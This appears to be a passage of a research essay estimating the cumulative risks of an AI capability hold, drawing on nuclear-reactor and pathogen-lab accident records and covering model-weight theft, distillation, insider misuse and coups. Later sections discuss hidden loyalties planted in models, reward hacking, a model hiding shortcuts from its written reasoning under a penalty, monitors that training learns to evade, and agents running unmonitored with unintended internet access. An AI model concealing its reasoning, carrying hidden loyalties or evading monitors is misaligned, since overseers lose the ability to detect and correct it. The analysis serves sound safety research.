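### Core damage in nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers measure risk per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. Their standard figure is core-damage frequency, which is how often the fuel is damaged so badly that its radioactive material could seriously harm the public if it escaped. They get this figure either by dividing the number of past core-damage accidents by reactor-years or by using probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates it from the plant's design.

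An assessment starts from a disturbance, such as the loss of outside electricity, and follows each way the safety systems could then work or fail. Analysts multiply the probabilities along every sequence that ends in core damage, then add the results. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators has a 3 percent chance of failing, and one time in five nobody restores power soon enough. The rate for this sequence is 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.2, or about once in 110,000 reactor-years.

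Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared calculated rates of core damage with observed rates. The calculated rates for 61 American reactors ranged from about 0.04 to 1 core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, with a median of 0.5. The observed rates depend on which events and reactors one counts.

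| Reactors and events counted | Events | Reactor-years | Events per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, including questionable cases | 11 | 14,400 | 8 |
| World, without questionable cases | 6 | 15,400 | 4 |
| World, Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors only | 4 | 14,500 | 3 |
| Boiling-water reactors with Fukushima-type containments | 3 | 1,900 | 16 |
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3 |

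The six events worldwide amount to a rate eight times the calculated American median. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds a smaller gap using a more cautious calculated rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, about one event would have been expected, but three to five occurred.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different groups of reactors. Siu and colleagues object that a worldwide count treats all reactors as identical and ignores decades of improvements, whereas the calculated figures describe American plants as they are now. The American record alone does not contradict the engineers' estimates, since their median rate implies about a 17 percent chance of at least one core-damage event in 3,840 reactor-years.

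But the calculations typically exclude sabotage and the effects of ageing, and they cannot include an accident sequence that nobody has thought of. Analysts developed detailed models of fires only after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found the calculated risk to be far too low. Defenders of the method reply that it is sound but that analysts have applied it too narrowly.

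Failures with a common cause produce the largest errors in such calculations. The tsunami at Fukushima knocked out backup generators at several reactors at once. In the invented example, suppose that a flood cuts the outside power and disables both generators once in 10,000 years. If core damage follows, that event is about eleven times as likely as the sequence the analyst calculated, in which the generators failed independently.

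An error of this size would greatly change how long a hold should last. In the worked example above, planners who calculate a total hazard of 0.5 percent a year would wait about 11 years. If the true hazard is eight times as high, the best wait is about three years. The reactor record does not show that an AI calculation would be this far off, but it is a good reason to check whether a plan would still work if it were.

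### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

Laboratories are a closer parallel in one respect, because a small mistake inside one could start a worldwide disaster. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the risk from experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible. They counted four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at American facilities, or 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. They put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year. By their estimate, such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

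They wrote that the figure might be too high, because much of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions and a virus that spreads among laboratory animals may not spread among people. They added that it might be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include facilities at other safety levels, which dilutes the infection rate, and because some countries have looser standards than the United States.

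Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such experiments in Rotterdam, started from the same record and reached a very different answer. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus. He set the infection rate below one in 70,000 worker-years and then reduced it for each precaution:

- by a factor of 10 for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs
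- by 65 percent for vaccination
- by 80 percent for antiviral drugs

He divided his estimate of the chance of onward spread by 100 because workers would have had vaccines and drugs, by another 100 because of quarantine, and by 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets. For a laboratory with ten workers, he concluded that an infection would spread outside less than once in 33 billion years.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. They added that many workers in the original record already had vaccines and treatment, so Fouchier had partly counted the same protection twice. Their strongest objection was based on three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which staff sent dangerous material out of a high-security laboratory because they wrongly believed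 it was harmless. Safety cabinets and vaccination programmes in the original laboratory don't protect the people who receive such a sample.

The reactor problem also applies to Fouchier's calculation. His precautions together reduce the risk by a factor of nearly three million only if no single mistake gets past all of them. If one accident in a thousand involves a mislabelled sample that leaves the building, they cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of a thousand. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of an AI system's filters, monitors and access controls also assumes that they fail independently.

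The US government later commissioned a much more detailed assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research of this kind at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. Even in this assessment, the highest estimate is fifty times the lowest. Two of the firm's staff later called for basic research on laboratory accidents in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017).

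A low yearly risk at one site adds up across many sites and years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories working in 2017 on bird-flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, 14 laboratories would together have a 0.14 to 1.4 percent chance of causing a pandemic each year, and 1.4 to 13 percent over ten years. The same arithmetic applies to a hold in which several companies run systems just below the threshold.

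### What a clean record can show

Fouchier concluded from 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection that the yearly rate was below 1 in 2,044, but the record supports a weaker conclusion. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance of n years without an event is e^(−hn), which falls to 5 percent when hn is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore produce no events in n years less than 5 percent of the time, and statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound. For the laboratories, this bound is 3/2,044, or 0.15 percent a year, which is only slightly lower than the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby had originally used.

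| Years without an event | Highest yearly rate the record allows |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

Four years without an event are therefore still compatible with a rate of 0.75 a year, which means a 53 percent chance of an event within any one year. Even a ten-year hold without an event could not show that the hazard had been below 5 percent a year, and at that hazard the best wait in the worked example was only 2.4 years.

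Adding more sites does not solve this problem. If ten companies each run their systems for four years without a catastrophe, the record covers 40 company-years and the upper bound falls to 7.5 percent a year for each company. But the ten companies together could still have a rate as high as 0.75 catastrophes a year, and the risk of a hold depends on that total.

The record rules out rates above the bound, but a rate just below it is not necessarily likely. Still, four years without an accident barely change an estimate. In the earlier example, where the rate was equally likely to be 1 or 10 percent, they would lower the estimate only from 5.5 to about 4.7 percent.

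Smaller incidents are more informative because there are more of them. For the United States from 2004 to 2010, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 reports of a possible release, 11 infections, and no spread to anyone else. The first two numbers give usable rates. The last stage, from infection to onward spread, is still uncertain, because 11 infections without spread are compatible with a chance of up to 24 percent for each. AI developers counting their own small incidents would face the same uncertainty about the last stage.

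### How well the comparison fits AI

A reactor stays much the same for decades, so its past failures help predict its future ones. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why the method used for reactors does not transfer easily to AI. Analysts can divide a power station into pumps, valves and breakers with known failure rates, but they cannot do this with a neural network. Fine-tuning and new releases also keep changing the system, and a capable AI may fail in ways its designers never listed. The paper therefore recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the assumptions behind each estimate.

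Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues are more hopeful about the method in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They credit it with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, and want regulators to require AI developers to use it. But they find that published AI estimates mostly measure what a model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate but doesn't show how an event would lead to harm. The estimates also tend to overlook failures that depend on one another, which is where the reactor and laboratory calculations were weakest.

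A hold would remove some of these difficulties. If capability stays at one level for years, operators gain experience with similar systems, and records from the second year are still relevant in the fifth. During a race, each new model makes part of the old record obsolete. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people would keep connecting the held systems to new tools and trusting them with more important work.

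Experience also tends to lower accident rates, and this is the best argument from these records for a long hold. Wheatley and colleagues studied 174 nuclear accidents and found that the rate of those causing more than $20 million in damage fell substantially from the 1970s, then levelled off after about 1990. They estimate the current rate at 0.2 to 0.3 percent per plant-year. Siu and colleagues report that the calculated chance of core damage somewhere in the United States fell from about 1 percent a year in the mid-1990s to 0.5 percent two decades later, partly because plants became safer and partly because the models improved.

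Learning at that pace would only slightly reduce the risk accumulated during a hold. If the accident hazard started at 1 percent a year and halved every twenty years, it would add up to 8.4 percent over ten years, compared with 10 percent at a constant rate. If it halved every three years, the total would be 3.9 percent. Software developers might manage the faster pace, since they can correct every copy of a model within days, while a reactor may need years of rebuilding. However, if the number of places where an accident could happen doubles each year, the rate at each place has to halve each year to keep the total yearly rate constant.

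The nuclear industry also learned much of what it knows from accidents it survived. A loss of control in an experimental reactor in Idaho led to a rule that reactors must tend to slow down by themselves, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to full-scale simulators for operators. AI developers would have to learn from incidents small enough to survive, which may not resemble the catastrophe they need to prevent.

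Fewer small accidents do not guarantee fewer disasters. Among the costly nuclear accidents, the median damage fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the worst accidents became much more damaging relative to the rest. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety systems may suppress small failures but still allow rare, extreme ones. If the same happened with AI, a falling incident count during a hold could make another year look safer than it would be.

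## Theft of model weights and misuse by insiders

Developers can switch the system off, repair it and continue the hold after most accidents, but not after a theft of model weights, because the thief keeps a working copy. The relevant risk is therefore the chance of at least one theft during the entire hold.

A stolen model also keeps its value longer in a hold than in a race. When developers release a better model every few months, a stolen one soon falls behind. During a hold nobody trains a better one, so a copy stolen in the first year still matches the best in the tenth. A spy agency can therefore spend years on a theft without the model becoming outdated.

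Theft can also move a model across the dangerous-capability threshold without making it more capable. The threshold depends on existing safeguards, many of which run on the developer's computers, outside the model. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists closed test environments, monitoring of models inside the company and protection against misuse by customers. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere escapes all of these. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove that training.

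### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for measuring protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research institute RAND (2024) published after interviewing about thirty experts. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
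| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Strong defences against one do not make up for weak defences against another. A company could guard its main data centre perfectly and still lose the weights because an engineer left a copy on a less secure machine. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

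The layers of defense at higher security levels protect much less if one cause can defeat several of them. For example, an administrator recruited by a foreign agency may hold the passwords to several layers.

RAND estimated how likely a single operation is to succeed and noted that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. The states that SL4 is meant to stop can each run more than 100 such operations a year. If they direct five at one laboratory in a year, and each has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft that year is almost 10 percent.

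Even very good security may not be enough for a long hold. Suppose a laboratory is so well protected that the best-funded effort in the world has only a 10 to 20 percent chance of stealing its weights within two years. At that rate, the chance over ten years is 41 to 67 percent.

In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

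### Where the leading laboratories stand

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the middle of this scale at best. Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, also puts them below SL3.

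Anthropic objected that RAND had made these assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact level, but Anthropic had already conceded the larger gap. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer could stop them.

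Anthropic has also changed the commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Its change log (2026) shows that in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats covered by the security standard for its stronger models. The current policy sets a higher goal for the industry as a whole, naming SL4 and recommending protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because it would otherwise fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists a RAND security level among these commitments. A hold that bound every company would remove Anthropic's concern about falling behind.

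There have been few confirmed losses of model weights. RAND counted one certain and one arguable case in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given its model to approved researchers and Mistral had given its to a customer, so neither leak seems to have required a break-in.

Outsiders and employees have also taken information about how AI systems are built. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and copied details of its technology, the *New York Times* reported the following year. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure.

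None of these accounts describes a government stealing the weights of a leading model, but that is only weak evidence that it has not happened. The absence of known thefts limits the possible yearly rate only if thefts would become known. RAND found that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the security officials it consulted said that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about.

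### Will the yearly rate rise or fall?

Attackers' tools will improve. In July 2026, OpenAI models autonomously broke into Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). RAND's Sella Nevo, who led the work on the security levels, expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers in particular. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the highest of those levels. In August, an open letter with more than 100 signatories warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*.

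A long hold also gives thieves time to copy a model slowly. Because weights fill terabytes, developers can defend against theft with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building. Two terabytes take 23 days to copy at one megabyte a second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. A model stolen that slowly during a race would be worthless by the time the thief had all of it, but in a ten-year hold it would still be among the best in the world, unless the developer had meanwhile changed the weights enough that the early pieces no longer fitted the late ones.

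If adversaries have intercepted encrypted weights, a long hold also gives them time to break the encryption while the model is still valuable. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten current encryption, and that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later.

Defenders also gain from time, perhaps more than attackers do. RAND thinks some of its measures will take years to put in place because they need new kinds of hardware and differently built data centres. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, agree that defence against the strongest attackers needs years of concerted work. No company can easily spend that long during a race. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,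 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to build new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay might grow if progress by January was too slow. Six weeks is a short time for such work, but the work has begun, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a first set of requirements for data centres at the highest security level.

A hold also stops new models from adding to attackers' hacking ability, provided that it binds the attackers' governments too. In a race, each new model can find software flaws that the previous one missed. During a hold, developers can run the best existing model over their own software and repair the flaws until it finds no more. Attackers with an equally good model would then find little to exploit. Developers would have to keep checking because new software brings new flaws, and these checks would not protect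 against bribery.

The rate probably falls if companies and governments use the time to build better defences, but much of the danger comes before those defences are ready. The table compares some hypothetical paths the rate could take.

| Hazard rate for theft | Chance of a theft within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 10% a year | 39% | 63% |
| Doubles every five years from 10% | 51% | 89% |
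| Halves every two years from 10% | 21% | 24% |
| 10% for three years, then 1% | 27% | 31% |
| 1% from the start | 5% | 10% |

If rebuilding takes three years and cuts the rate to a tenth, 26 of the 31 percentage points of risk fall within those three years. Hardening the data centres before the hold begins would avoid most of that, though in a race it would also mean waiting longer at the start.

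Model weights are harder to protect when they are used to serve customers. At SL5, most copies of the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, but the copies that serve customers need one. RAND wrote that developers need further research before they can serve customers at that level of security. A hold that stops training but not sales therefore keeps the hardest copies to protect in use.

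The techniques that improve AI systems are harder to guard than model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found 44 ways to steal these techniques. A thief may need only a few lines of code, a glance at a screen or a short conversation. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Against the strongest states, they think laboratories might also need isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work. Plan A avoids part of the problem by requiring companies to publish their new algorithms, except those the consortium considers too dangerous to use. A thief with stolen weights would want these unpublished algorithms to push the model past the held level.

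### From a theft to a catastrophe

Suppose the hazard rate for theft is 10 percent a year and one theft in five leads to a catastrophe. Theft then adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe in the first year. It adds less in later years, because a copy may already be out and another theft would then do little extra harm. The total after T years is

0.20 × (1 − e^(−0.10T)),

which is 8 percent after five years and 13 percent after ten. It never exceeds 20 percent, however long the hold lasts.

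The one in five figure is invented, and the true figure depends on who steals the model. A government might keep the model secret and use it much as its developer did. A criminal group might sell it or put it on the internet, where anyone could run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The original is therefore still worth guarding after one government has stolen a copy, because another thief might release it.

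The formula also assumes that a theft does its harm soon or not at all. But Clymer and colleagues point out that a leaked system can continue to improve. A thief could use the stolen software to build stronger systems without recruiting talented researchers. Suppose each year that a thief has a stolen copy carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Theft now adds 0.2 percentage points in the first year of the hold but more than 2 in the tenth, for a total of 15 percent. The yearly risk rises because the chance that a copy has already been stolen keeps growing, even though thieves are no more successful. Outsiders who reached the held level through their own research would pose much the same danger.

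### Distillation

Another company can reproduce much of what a model can do without stealing its weights. In distillation, the company sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The resulting model only approximates the original, and the company still needs computing power and a reasonably good model to start from.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal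 in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing ones. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, better blocking could preserve much of the American lead during a hold, but otherwise rivals will catch up anyway.

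Distillation lets rivals gain a model's capabilities gradually, so a hazard rate, which describes the chance of a single event, doesn't fit it well. If rivals close a fifth of the remaining gap each year, they will have closed 67 percent of the original gap after five years and 89 percent after ten. In a race, developers widen the gap again with each new model, but nothing widens it during a hold. Developers can slow distillation by banning suspicious accounts and limiting how many questions each customer asks, but they can't stop it completely while they still sell access to the model.

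### Insiders who already have access

Insiders may be able to misuse a model without stealing its weights, because the company has already given them access to it. An employee could have an internal model break into a competitor's computers, collect material for blackmail or find confidential information to trade on. Most such misuse would be criminal but not catastrophic. It would be catastrophic if AI let one person do what used to take many, such as developing a biological weapon or seizing control of a country.

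*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses seizures of power. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a leader needs far fewer people to agree. The paper's main concerns are AI workforces that obey a few leaders rather than the law, powerful abilities that only a few people can use, and hidden loyalties. A system with a hidden loyalty secretly serves one person or group but behaves normally in tests.

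Plan A stops at top-expert-dominating AI, which could do much of the planning, hacking and persuasion that a coup would need. As these systems take over a larger share of government and military work during the hold, fewer people are left who could refuse an order. The hazard rate for a seizure of power can therefore rise while capability stays the same.

Some people already have exclusive access to stronger models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and planned to use it only internally, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. In another lapse, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a test, which the company noticed only in a later review. Similar oversights might let an employee use the company's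 agents for private ends without being noticed.

A hidden loyalty needs only one successful act of tampering, after which it stays in the model until somebody finds it. If insiders plant one at a rate of 2 percent a year and auditors take five years on average to find it, the chance that the model has a hidden loyalty at any given time settles at about 9 percent. If auditors take one year on average, it settles at about 2 percent. A hold should help because auditors can study the same model for longer, though each retraining gives an insider another opportunity. The worst case is a loyalty that is still in place when the held systems help build their successors, since they could pass it on.

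### How many people, for how long

Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Several million people in the US usually have security clearances, so very roughly one cleared person in a million becomes a known spy each year.

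The rate of spying could be much higher among people with access to valuable model weights. The record leaves out spies who were never caught, and most people with clearances know little that a foreign government would pay for. If we guess that investigators catch one spy in ten and that only one cleared person in a hundred has secrets worth buying, the estimate rises a thousandfold, to one in 1,000 a year among people with such secrets.

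| People with access | Chance of a betrayal within ten years, at 1 in 1,000,000 a year | At 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Almost certain |

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was neither necessary nor feasible. The number hardly matters at the lower rate, but at the higher one it determines whether the weights can be kept secret at all during a ten-year hold. RAND suggests easing the conflict by having employees work through software that lets them use the model but not copy it. That would reduce theft, but it would not stop employees from misusing the model through that software.

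Restricting access can slow the safety research that justifies the hold. In the worked example, with a total hazard of 3 percent a year and research that lowers the transition risk at a rate of 25 percent a year, the best possible chance of success is 79 percent. If tighter access cuts the hazard to 2 percent and the research rate drops to 20 percent, the chance of success still rises to 81 percent. If the research rate drops to 15 percent instead, the chance is 78 percent, which is lower than without the restriction.

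A longer hold also gives trustworthy people more time to change. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 to pay off debts. He passed two lie-detector tests before his arrest in 1994. Screening new recruits would not have caught him, so a long hold requires repeated checks even on people who have been reliable for years.

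Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions reduces the risk, but how much depends on who chooses the approver. Suppose 100 people have access, each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of attempting serious misuse, and one colleague in 100 would knowingly go along with it. Without a second approver, the total risk is about 10 percent a year. If a computer chooses the approver at random, the rate of successful misuse falls to 0.1 percent a year. If the insider can choose among the other 99 people, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is willing. If the insider also knew whom to ask, the rate would stay above 6 percent a year.

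Honest approvers also make mistakes. If they approve one bad request in twenty, the rate under random selection rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.6 percent. If AI agents take over the approving, adding more of them may not help, because an insider who tampers with the model they share affects every agent. Chief executives are the hardest to restrain, because they can often change the rules on who must approve.

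### One central project or several

Governments could leave work at the held level with several companies or bring it all into one project, which would mean fewer sites to guard. If every site has a 4 percent hazard of theft per year, the chance of a theft within ten years is 33 percent with one site and 86 percent with five. The true difference is probably smaller, because every attacker would concentrate on the single project and its hazard would be higher than that of any one company today. However, a government could also protect it much better.

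However, a central project gives each insider more power. Someone who gains control of it doesn't face the rivals with equally capable AI that they would face after taking over one company among several.

An invented comparison shows how large this danger has to be before it outweighs the better security. Suppose each site has a 4 percent yearly hazard of theft, and one theft in five leads to a catastrophe. Theft then adds 0.8 points of catastrophe risk a year with one project and 2.4 with three companies. Let s be the yearly rate at which an insider at the single project seizes power. With three companies, attempts are three times as common, but suppose that rivals defeat nine in ten of them, so the rate is 0.3s. The two arrangements are equally dangerous when

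0.8 + s = 2.4 + 0.3s,

which gives an s of about 2.3 percent a year. Below that, the single project is safer. The answer depends heavily on the nine in ten. If rivals defeated only half of the attempts, three companies would be worse on both counts.

Plan A keeps several projects. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, each country would regulate its own companies, and all countries could check what the others were doing. This makes it hard for one leader to gain exclusive control, but it leaves many sites to guard.

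Governments could reduce the number of sites that need guarding without putting fewer people in charge. Several companies might keep their models in one heavily guarded data centre, where nobody could copy or retrain a model without approval from at least two of the companies. The United States and China are unlikely to share a data centre, but each could have its own, which would leave two sites to guard rather than five or ten.

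## Misalignment that goes undetected for years

An insider can plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but ordinary training can also give a model unintended aims. If that model behaves well in tests, its developers could run it for years without discovering those aims. The risk need not accumulate over time as the risk of theft does, because the model may have had the flaw, or lacked it, from the start.

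### A system that is either sound or flawed

Suppose a system never changes during the hold. If it is sound, it never does grave harm of this kind. If it is flawed, it does grave harm at a rate of λ a year. Let q be the chance that it is flawed. The chance of grave harm within T years is then

q(1 − e^(−λT)).

With invented values of 10 percent for q, the probability that a flaw exists, and 30 percent a year for λ, the rate at which an existing flaw causes harm, the cumulative risk is 2.6 percent after one year, 7.8 percent after five and 9.5 percent after ten. It never exceeds 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that no flaw exists. If the hazard rate were constant, the same first-year risk would grow to 12 percent after five years and 23 percent after ten.

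As in the earlier example of an uncertain yearly rate, years without harm make the safer possibility more likely, so the hazard rate falls. It starts at q times λ, or 3 percent a year. After five years without harm, the chance that the system is flawed has fallen to 2.4 percent and the hazard rate to 0.7 percent a year.

This can change how long a hold should last. If misalignment were the only danger of waiting in the worked example above, the best wait would be 4.6 years with a constant hazard rate. But if the system is either sound or flawed, the hazard falls faster than the transition risk, so waiting another year always helps. Accidents and thefts would still limit the wait.

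Running more copies raises λ, since a flawed system gets more chances to do harm, but it doesn't raise q, the chance that the model is flawed. The total risk from one unchanging model would therefore stay below 10 percent even if the number of copies doubled every year. Running more kinds of model can push the total risk above 10 percent. If five companies each have a model with an independent 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 41 percent, and the risk after five years is 33 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for a single model. The true figure would probably be lower, because companies that train in similar ways are likely to make the same mistakes. Plan A requires them to publish their methods, which would make their models more alike.

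### What can make a sound system flawed

Real systems would change during a hold, and some changes would bring a new chance that the system is misaligned. A hold on capability permits most of these changes. Even a strict hold, in which developers may not alter the weights, would prevent only some of them.

| Change | Does a capability limit forbid it? | Does a strict hold forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
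| Retraining to fix faults or suit customers | No | Yes |
| New tools and tasks | No | No |
| Memory that lasts from one job to the next | No | No, unless the weights store it |
| Held systems helping to build their successors | Only the training of a more capable successor | All training of successors, but not the research for it |

Retraining is the clearest case. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A developer who retrains a model held below dangerous capability on new customers' work could therefore strengthen an unwanted trait without making the model more capable.

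New tools and tasks don't change a model's weights, but they can put it in settings where it has flaws that didn't appear before. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that tries to satisfy the user in ordinary chat but thinks about how it will be scored when a task resembles its training. Safety tests done before the hold cover only the tasks that people had thought of by then.

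Memory can change a system's behaviour without any training. An agent that keeps notes uses its earlier conclusions in later jobs, and other agents that read the notes may pick up its mistakes. Two copies with identical weights can come to behave differently in this way, so a test of one copy reveals less about the other.

Systems that help build their successors can pass on their flaws. Suppose a flawed system does so half the time, and a successor otherwise has the usual 10 percent chance of being flawed. If the held system has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the successor's chance is 14.5 percent. The resulting harm would come after the hold, so it counts as part of the transition risk.

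How much retraining adds to the risk depends on whether it removes old flaws. The table keeps q at 10 percent and λ at 30 percent a year.

| Retraining during the hold | Risk after one year | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 7.8% | 9.5% |
| Every five years, replacing old flaws | 2.6% | 7.8% | 15% |
| Every year, replacing old flaws | 2.6% | 12% | 23% |
| Every year, leaving old flaws in place | 2.6% | 25% | 53% |

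If each year's retraining is an independent draw, the risk is the same as under a constant yearly rate. If retraining can add flaws but never removes them, the hazard rises from year to year. Retraining by the same method is probably less risky than either, because a method that produced a sound model once is likely to do so again. A strict hold would keep the risk at the level in the first row, but developers could respond to a flaw they found only by switching the model off or restricting what it does.

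### How developers can miss it

Researchers can look for misalignment by reading a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This can mislead, as the accidental penalty at Google mentioned above shows. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, was also applied to the written reasoning.

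Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Words to do with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone who counted only the suspicious words would have thought the problem was going away.

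If those features track shortcuts exactly, the number of shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the omissions. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

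Penalizing actions can have a similar effect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works at the start of training may no longer work by the end, because training rewards whatever the monitor fails to catch. During a hold, developers who repeatedly retrain a model until the monitor stops raising alarms could end up with a model that merely avoids triggering them.

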